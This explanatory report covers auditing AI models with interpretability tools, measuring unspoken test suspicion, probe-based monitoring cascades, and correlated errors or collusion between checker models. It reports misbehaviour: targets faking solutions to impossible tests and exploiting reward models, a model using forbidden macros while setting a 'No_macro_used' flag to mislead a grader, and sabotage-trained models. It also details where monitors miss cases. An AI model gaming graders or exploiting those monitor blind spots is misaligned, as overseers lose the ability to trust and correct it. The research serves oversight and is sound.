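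Even with good evidence, agents sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder produced labels about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the target an impossible problem. Another target's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for flattery. A judge who already knows the answer can easily recognise such evidence, so the quick tests overestimate how much it will help an agent.

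### When features helped

One target, trained on documents and by imitation, expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. When it could only chat with the target, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, presumably because it seldom had a reason to ask about legislation.

The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the sparse autoencoder. The labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which gave the agent a subject to ask about but not the target's opinion. The agent questioned the target about AI policy until it found that the target opposed regulation of AI in particular.

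An imprecise output can provide this kind of lead, but the case is weak evidence for sparse autoencoders. The researchers had tuned the tool's filters on twelve targets, including this one, so the tool may do less well on an unfamiliar model. Other tools did better on the same target. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion. Across all the targets, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit.

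None of the tools that use internals helped with another target, which gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Assisted user sampling produced invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the target treated people from different AI companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with imitation training.

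### An agent with a natural language autoencoder

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined the target that exploits reward models, to test whether an agent could use NLA explanations to discover the target's motive without access to the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it did not know about the original game, and gave it different combinations of conversation, an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and training-data search.

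The NLA and the sparse autoencoder were both trained on generic text that did not include the invented documents. Both used activations from just before the middle of the target model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Unlike the sparse autoencoder, the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained whatever the target had learned from the documents.

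A report succeeded if it established that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, and listing the chocolate and the other odd habits was not enough. Evidence could come from the training data, the name of the Oxford study, or internals in which the target labeled its own behaviour as a reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers had added internals to the accepted evidence because an earlier grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on them. The change seems fair, but it makes the results hard to compare with those from 2025, which also came from a different agent.

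Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then requested NLA explanations for different parts of the reply. Some explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

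The sparse autoencoder also produced relevant outputs, including a feature for chocolate in recipes. But it had no feature for reward-model bias, so the agent learned about one habit but not what connected it to the others. The NLA mainly helped by supplying that connection. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

The source of the connection is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training bringing out knowledge latent in the target. But a verbalizer whose weights encode the fictional study could also infer "reward-model bias" from an activation about chocolate, even if the target was not representing the bias at that moment. The explanation would still give the agent true information about this target, because the verbalizer's knowledge came from the target's weights, but it would be weaker evidence about why the target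 wrote that particular recipe.

The result also depended on which layer the NLAs were trained on. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the target model mentioned its individual habits but not reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer could have missed the motive.

Adding an NLA improved the agents' success rate when they could search all the training data. When they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA didn't help. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to originate there, and they did worse than agents with only the first-stage data.

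### Agents that explain circuits

Agents can also investigate how a model performs a task. A circuit is a set of network components that together produce some behaviour. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested agents on 84 small networks with 163 components. Other researchers had built each network to follow a short program, so the role of every component was known.

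One network computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. An agent examining one of the network's components noticed that the component's output had a different size for "x" than for other tokens, and hypothesised that the component detects "x". To test this, the agent planned to swap the component's activations between "x" and other tokens and check whether the network's outputs changed as if the tokens themselves had been swapped. If a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent revises it, trying at most three hypotheses per component.

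| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component's general role correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Overall task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

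The three stronger models almost always formed hypotheses that followed from their observations. They had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked.

Testing improved the results. Without it, Gemini's accuracy on the overall task fell from 83% to 69% and Claude's from 75% to 65%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that testing also improved feature labels. One feature was first labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but testing showed that it activated on informal French. Most such improvements came in the first or second round of revision.

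Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network, instead inferring the task from the example inputs and outputs. It still identified the overall task as often as the structured agent did. Like the simulators that predicted well without using an explanation, it could get the answer right without learning anything from the network's internals.

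The researchers also tested the agents on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Human raters judged that Claude correctly described eight of the circuit's ten components, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini one. Gemini had done best at identifying the overall task on the small networks. On Llama, it often assumed that a component caused the answer because the logit lens showed the answer there, although intervening on some of these components had little effect.

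### Outputs that suit an agent

Raw interpretability outputs overwhelm agents as well as people. The sparse autoencoder tool in AuditBench runs the target model on 50 prompts and collects the labels of the 50 most active features at each token. If the prompts averaged 40 tokens, this would give 100,000 labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes labels about grammar and other low-level patterns, then scores how well the remaining labels at each token fit together. The tool drops tokens that score below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a lower threshold let in too much noise and a higher one removed too much evidence.

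The activation oracle in AuditBench answers one standard question five times at every token, before the agent has asked anything. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose questions or tokens, but it also can't query the oracle about a hypothesis it forms later. The assisted prompting tools avoid this limitation by letting the agent give the second model a hint about what to look for.

Summaries save reading, but Petri's summaries also limited what agents investigated, even though the agents could open the full transcripts. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) shortens passages without interpreting them. Its auditor sees the first 600 characters of each transcript block and can request the rest. The paper also found that an automated auditor's success can depend on the context it receives. Another option is to rank the outputs. Torrielli and colleagues argue that when an auditor has no list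 of possible answers, the order of an oracle's answers matters more than exact confidence values, because the auditor will check the most confident answers first.

Some of this probably suits people too, since they also benefit from shorter outputs and access to the originals. But an agent can read 100 sampled replies faster than a person can, and it may need more help keeping track of a long investigation. Anthropic cites the agents' trouble with long investigations as a reason not to draw confident conclusions from the agents' results about which tools would help human auditors. None of the agent experiments gave the same outputs to people for comparison.

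The use of NLAs in real audits also differs from an open-ended game. In one case Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a task that prohibited macros, which are reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The suspicious line was already visible, so the explanations only had to suggest a reason for it. An agent looking for an unknown behaviour first has to decide which conversation and tokens to examine.

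A person and an agent can also share the work. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a person working with an auditing agent had identified three models trained to sabotage the company, without misclassifying two harmless ones. The sabotage models had not been trained in concealment, which made this test easier than AuditBench in that respect.

### Whether stronger agents will close the gap

The agent in AuditBench was a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent would probably use its tools more often, write better tests and think of more hypotheses. Khan and colleagues' results partly support this, since the three strongest models formed better hypotheses and planned better tests than Qwen.

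The CHIVE experiments in *Would this change your answer?* test stronger agents on behaviours that nobody planted. The agents must predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, without running the edit themselves. They can use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

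None of the three tools helped Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro do better than they did by reading the conversation alone. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The agents did use the outputs, and some outputs improved their answers, but others were misleading or lacked the relevant information.

This matters for the argument about stronger agents because the task removes one of the main difficulties in AuditBench, which is thinking of a hypothesis. Here the agent is given one to judge. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly gave the cause for only 0.6%. A more intelligent agent may be better at guessing the connection, but it could make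 much the same guess from the conversation alone.

The task also suits these tools poorly, because the conversation already contains most of the clues. The NLA did help with the target that had a hidden motive, which had information about a study that its conversations never mentioned. Stronger agents may therefore gain more from interpretability outputs when looking for information a model does not reveal than when looking for the part of a prompt that caused a mistake.

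*Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still lists clear gains for agents from interpretability tools as an open challenge. Stronger agents will also be better at ordinary questioning, so the tools will have to find things that questioning misses. AuditBench's hardest targets would be a good place to show this because chat alone still leaves most of their behaviours undiscovered, but the tools that use internals have so far made results worse on average.

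## Chains of model readers in safety audits and monitoring

An investigator agent can go back to its target when an interpretability output looks doubtful, but many safety measurements don't include this step. In these measurements, one model describes an activation, another grades the description, a program counts the grades, and a person sees the total. Anthropic used such a chain to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the method in enough detail to check each step.

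### Why unspoken suspicion matters

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for this effect and reported the results in its system card, the testing report published with a model's release. Researchers weakened a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. In automated audits, Opus 4.6 then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests. In three other tests, including one designed to tempt the model into blackmail, it still almost never misbehaved.

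Developers usually measure suspicion by having a model search the target's written reasoning for mentions of a test, which can mislead them when comparing models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. When AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of tests, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only spontaneous mentions would have made the newer model look less suspicious.

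### From 50 tokens to one verdict

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured suspicion from activations in four steps:

1. A program picks 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in a transcript, leaving out calls to tools.
2. The verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation at each token.
3. A judge model decides whether each description shows awareness of a test.
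4. The program flags the transcript if the judge says yes to any of the 50.

In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, it chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning contained no mention of suspicion. But one description read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Most descriptions are less clear, and the researchers found the judge difficult to design. The judge has to accept descriptions that refer to a test and reject ones that only describe a task's format or subject. It accepted "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to the coding benchmark SWE-bench, but rejected "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code", which describes the same kind of problem. It also rejected a description of an Indian chemistry exam, because a student might bring exam questions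 to an assistant.

The descriptions for one transcript come to some 25,000 tokens, so people read only a small sample.

### Results on 16 evaluations

The researchers ran the chain on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. For comparison, they used ordinary user conversations and transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They also included conversations that Anthropic's filters had flagged as harmful, because these superficially resemble alignment tests.

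The chain flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. The researchers treated this 4% rate as the approximate noise level. On 10 of the 16 tests, the chain flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. Anthropic gives rates of 26% for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

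The noise level is uncertain because it is based on only 2 flags in 50 transcripts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test on which the chain flagged 8% of transcripts might be no different from ordinary coding. The gap between 26% and 4% is much harder to explain by chance.

Oddly, in the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the chain flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly blame the sampling, since a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But even descriptions of tokens right beside the remark did not mention a test.

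In an earlier version of the chain, used for the system card, Anthropic had an activation oracle instead of the verbalizer, with the same 50 tokens and the same rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Anthropic found very high rates of unspoken suspicion on the blackmail test. The transcripts and the judges may also have differed, but changing the model that reads the activations seems to have changed the result considerably.

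### How small errors add up

The rule that one positive flags a transcript makes the result very sensitive to rare mistakes. If each description has a probability *p* of a false positive, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent transcript is

$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

The chain flags about 5% of innocent transcripts when *p* is 0.1% and about 39% when *p* is 1%. The last column of the table shows a stricter rule that requires two positive descriptions.

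| Chance that one description is positive | Transcripts flagged, one positive needed | Transcripts flagged, two positives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 3% | 78% | 44% |
| 10% | 99% | 97% |

The 4% of coding transcripts corresponds to roughly one positive in 1,200 descriptions, and the 26% on SWE-bench Verified to about one in 170. Because positives are so rare, a small change in how often the verbalizer mentions benchmarks, or in how strictly the judge grades, could change these percentages substantially.

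Real errors are probably not independent. Descriptions of tokens in the same transcript share a subject, and if something in that subject causes the verbalizer to make one error, it may cause others. The false positives are then concentrated in a few transcripts. In the extreme case, where a transcript's 50 descriptions are either all right or all wrong, a 1% error rate per description would cause only 1% of innocent transcripts to be flagged. The next section covers errors that several models share, which are harder to deal with.

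The same table shows how often the chain can miss real suspicion. Suppose Opus 4.6 suspects a test during 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response. Each sampled token has a 1% chance of landing in that passage, so the chain finds it about 39% of the time, even if the verbalizer and the judge make no mistakes. If the verbalizer mentions the suspicion at only half of those tokens, the figure drops to 22%. Requiring two positives would remove most false alarms but also miss most of these brief suspicions.

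For these reasons Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and warn against treating the percentages as probabilities. A result of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measurement only to compare one test or condition with another.

### Three ways to check the measurement

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 suspects, so the researchers changed things that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the measurement changed accordingly. For example, they compared tests with real use.

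Another was steering, in which the researchers compared Opus 4.6's activations on a prompt about undergoing a test with those on a matched control prompt. While the model responded, they added or subtracted the difference at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of an activation. On all six tests they tried, adding the difference raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered that share, even on knowledge benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test.

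In the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. One chemistry question had asked the model to identify a compound from a list of measurements and four options. In the new version, a user says they have just made the compound in a lab and want help identifying it. The chain flagged the same or a smaller share of transcripts on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

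The steering result is the weakest evidence of the three. Steering adds a direction associated with tests to the same activations that the verbalizer then describes, so more descriptions would probably mention tests even if the model's suspicion hadn't changed. The result mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem, but a prompt that looks less like a benchmark question also makes the verbalizer less likely to mention benchmarks, whether or not the model had recognised one.

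Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect this kind of guessing to be limited, because the verbalizer receives one activation at a time and can't combine clues from the whole conversation. They prefer the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, because the model could then put together clues it had not connected at the time, or lie. Their argument is reasonable, but they present it as speculation.

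### What checks by people establish

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and disagreed with the judge on only five or six. That 97% agreement is good for a difficult distinction, but it doesn't show that the judge's error rate is low enough for the one-positive rule. If the judge wrongly accepted 3% of innocent descriptions, the chain would flag 78% of innocent transcripts. The real rate must be far lower, because the chain flagged only 4% of the coding transcripts.

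Even if the judge had made no mistakes on 186 innocent descriptions, its true error rate could be as high as 1.6%, enough to flag more than half of innocent transcripts. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent descriptions with no false positives. Checking ordinary transcripts from start to finish, as the researchers did with Claude Code, is a more efficient way to measure false alarms.

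Hand grading cannot test the verbalizer, because the people grading see the same text as the judge. When a description contains the words "this is a safety evaluation context", the judge and both people will agree that it refers to a test. They will agree even if the verbalizer generated the sentence without any basis in the activation, or inferred it from an activation that represented only an engineer's affair. Their agreement shows that the judge interpreted the text correctly, but not whether the text was true of the activation.

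How researchers choose the examples also matters. In the auditing game with the model that exploits reward models, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then froze the instructions and used the judge on every run. This procedure guaranteed agreement on the 22 reports, so that agreement is little evidence of how the judge performs on new ones. The researchers could have tested this by grading a second set of reports by hand after the freeze.

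### A model with a known answer

To test the step that people can't check, researchers need a target whose suspicions they know. In November 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* presented one based on Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models called X100, which add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it not to mention tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When the model's instructions identify it as an X100, a § in its answer shows that it suspects a test, even though its reasoning doesn't mention one.

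The model's use of the symbol depends on what it learns about its situation. It added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but to only 0.1% when the instructions also stated that this was not an evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They tested ten probes, 22 ways of using the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens turns an activation into likely words, but it uses an average of how later layers transform activations. All the tools were built from the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol means. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for the best version of each tool, using the activation just before the model starts to reason.

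| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (built to study awareness of tests) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (also built to study it) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median of the four | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

None of the tools was reliable across all four sets, and even these scores overstate their performance because the researchers picked the best version of each tool after seeing the results. An untrained copy of Qwen, used in place of the oracle and selected in the same way, had a median of 0.58. On BBH, all three tools did worse than a much simpler method, which predicts the symbol from the prompt's first word. That word is always "Answer" or "Make", and it gives an AUROC of 0.97.

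The study did not include NLAs, so it doesn't directly test the estimate for Opus 4.6. Because a model may recognise a test only once it has started to reason, the researchers also tried activations from the reasoning and the answer, but overall each tool did best just before the reasoning began. The symbol tracks the signs of an exam question well, but not the signs that someone is testing the model's intentions. On a set of agentic safety tests, which are the closest to the blackmail scenario, the model added the symbol to only 0.4% of answers even when told that it was in an evaluation. The symbol therefore can't serve as a known answer on those tests.

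The study sets a harder standard than the three manipulations. The manipulations showed that the average rate over many transcripts moves in the right direction, while the symbol tests whether a tool is right about a particular transcript. A measurement that passes the first test can still fail the second. For example, if Opus 4.6 recognised every SWE-bench problem, a chain that flagged 26% of them would clearly separate the benchmark from ordinary coding but would miss the suspicion in about three out of four transcripts.

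### Probes that decide what larger models read

Using 25,000 tokens per transcript is feasible in an audit but not for a company monitoring millions of conversations. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model in training. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute examines everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more.

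OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and human responders, who aim to intervene before an incident escalates.

Probes suit the lowest layer of a monitoring chain because they take almost no extra compute once the target has computed its activations. For a model the size of Qwen3.5-27B, a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, one for each number in the activation. A reviewing model of the same size needs roughly 27 billion, about five million times as many. If the probe passes 1% of traffic to the reviewer, the reviewer adds about 1% to the compute needed to read everything once. Reviewing all the traffic would double it.

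Errors add up differently in a cascade than in the 50-token measurement. There, one positive was enough, so false alarms accumulated. In a cascade every layer has to agree before a person hears of a case, so false alarms shrink at each layer while missed cases accumulate. Suppose that 100 of a million transcripts contain misbehaviour, and that the probe and the reviewer each catch 90% of the bad transcripts they receive and wrongly flag 1% of the innocent ones. With independent errors, the numbers are as follows:

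| Stage | Bad transcripts | Innocent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Passed on by the probe | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Passed on by the reviewer | 81 | about 100 |

A person receives about 181 cases, of which 45% are real. Without the reviewer, fewer than 1% would be real. However, 19 bad transcripts never reach a person, and adding more layers can only increase that number. A company would therefore want the probe to flag transcripts liberally, since later layers cannot recover what it misses.

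Spot checks can show how many of the system's alarms are false, but they rarely find the cases it missed. Reading 50 of the 181 cases gives a good estimate of how many are false alarms. To find what the probe missed, a reviewer would have to search about 990,000 unflagged transcripts for ten bad ones, and a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any. Testing the system on cases known to be bad is more practical. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has testers try to get past the monitors. These tests measure how often the monitors catch the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already seen or imagined.

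When a probe like Goodfire's reward-hacking detector flags something, the next reader learns where to look but not why it was flagged. If that reader also sees the probe's score, it may defer to the score instead of judging the case itself, and the table's assumption that the two judgments are independent would no longer hold.

### Internal evidence in system cards

System cards describe a similar sorting process for training data. *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training. It flagged transcripts in which a sparse autoencoder feature for a concept such as reward hacking, deception or distress reached the 99th percentile of activation. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 also reports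 white-box probing.

A percentile threshold helps find the most suspicious transcripts, but the number it flags is not evidence of how much misbehaviour there is. If each of 20 unrelated features flags its top 1% of transcripts, together they flag about 18%, even when the model has done nothing wrong. The evidence comes later, when someone examines what the model did.

People did more of the work in the individual investigations of Opus 4.6. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some NLA descriptions referred to deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, not earlier, and concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. A judge that looked for any mention of deception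 would have flagged the transcript. The researchers then traced which features had led to the answer, and the trace supported the other part of the NLA's account, that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that more than on the tool's result.

In another case, called "answer thrashing", Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that a triangle's area was 24 but kept writing 48. According to the system card, Anthropic had mistakenly rewarded the model for answering 48 in training. An activation oracle described the problem as a classic one whose standard answer is 48, and a trace of features led back to one for saying "48" that was active while the model read the question. The oracle's description alone could have been a guess, but the trace and the faulty training label separately supported the same explanation. The automated estimate of suspicion has no such separate evidence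 for any single transcript.

When people do not step in like this, the reader and its judge are often closely related models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that most of the evaluators in that card came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In the work on Opus 4.6, Claude models wrote the descriptions, graded them, rewrote the prompts and judged whether the new prompts were more realistic.

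### Monitoring beyond written reasoning

Internal evidence still mostly supplements text-based monitoring. In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe the common arrangement as a language model that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. They found that many of the properties this arrangement depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

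This is a reason for reading activations, but it doesn't make the available tools good enough. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Newer models may also change what is worth measuring. In an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. For such a model, a chain that detects suspicion would flag nearly every test, so an auditor would learn little from it. The auditor would need to know whether the suspicion changes the model's behavior. Finding out requires an experiment like the one on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic weakened the model's internal sense of being tested and observed how it behaved.

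## Shared mistakes and collusion between models

A second model is a useful check on the first only if it notices what the first one missed. Suppose a target model is planning to sabotage a task. A verbalizer describes one of the target's activations without mentioning sabotage, and the model that checks the description gives it a good score. An overseer who sees only the score can't tell which of three things has happened:

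| | What happens | Needs a motive? | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated error | Both models miss the same thing | No | A checker with different weaknesses |
| Co-adaptation | Training gives the two models a private convention | No | A checker that did not train with the writer |
| Collusion | The models withhold something from an overseer because doing so serves a goal | Yes | Removing what they gain by withholding it |

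If the models made correlated errors, neither would recognise the plan as sabotage. If they had co-adapted, the description would contain a harmless-sounding phrase that only the checker connects with sabotage. If they were colluding, both would recognise the plan and hide it from the overseer. The private codes Dingeto found in small NLAs are co-adaptation, because nothing in that experiment gave the models a reason to hide anything.

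### How much a second checker adds

Suppose that two checkers each miss a share *p* of bad cases, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one checker's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same cases. The chance that both miss a case is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that both checkers miss the same case by coincidence, and the second is the chance added by shared weaknesses. If each checker misses 10% of bad cases, 1% get past both when their misses are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the second checker misses 55% of the bad cases that got past the first.

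A company can estimate the correlation between two checkers' misses by planting bad cases. If each checker misses 20 of 200 planted cases and their misses are independent, both should miss about two of the same cases. If they both miss 11, the correlation is about 0.5.

The harm from correlated errors depends on how the company combines the two verdicts. When either checker can raise an alarm, correlation lets more bad cases through. In a cascade, where both have to flag a case, it mostly adds false alarms. The earlier example was a cascade of a probe and a reviewing model. Assuming independent errors, it sent a person 81 bad transcripts and about 100 innocent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of error, the person would receive about 86 bad transcripts and 5,000 innocent ones. The share of these transcripts that are bad would fall from 45% to less than 2%.

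### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies made them. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, but those problems would also affect a panel of checkers.

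Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the real figure is 91%, *κ* is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two checkers with the same miss rate and only two possible verdicts, *κ* equals *r* above. The full measure also accounts for the probability that a model gives to each option. Across 130 models, this measure rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. If that trend has continued, checkers are becoming less independent as they improve.

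More recent work measures what this does to panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

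$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar r}$$

By this formula, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Differences in item difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between this panel and one with independent judges.

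*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 judges that checked labels for online products. Their combined votes were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If two checkers each miss 10% of cases, these correlations mean that both miss 5.8% of cases when they share a family and 4.1% when they don't. Independent checkers would both miss 1%, so choosing the second checker from another family removes about a third of the extra shared misses.

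These studies used ordinary questions and labels. Errors could be more correlated among models that read NLA explanations, because every judge depends on the same text. If the verbalizer leaves something out, even a diverse panel of judges will miss it.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also distort a result by preferring certain writers. This is difficult to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may simply have written the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other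 seven judges placed it. All eight models did this, including some whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. The effect was slightly weaker when the judges saw the writers' names, so hiding names does not solve the problem.

The preference extends to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older open model families and found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from judges in the others. A cruder calculation that ignored answer quality would have shown a 16-point bias for Qwen, whose answers were better, and none for Yi, whose answers were worse. After correcting for quality, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

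Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity. The judge could predict text from its own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof of cause, but one possible explanation is that the judge gives higher marks to text that resembles what it would have written, without any loyalty to its family.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not, and one small Llama model marked its own answers down. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, though the Llama model was more accurate. This probably happens through a different mechanism, in which a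 judge that would make the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right.

Both mechanisms could affect interpretability. A verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, so its explanations will probably be familiar to a judge from the target's family. This matters most when the judge grades something loosely defined, such as how plausible or well supported a report is, and should matter less when the judge checks whether a named chronicle appears in a text.

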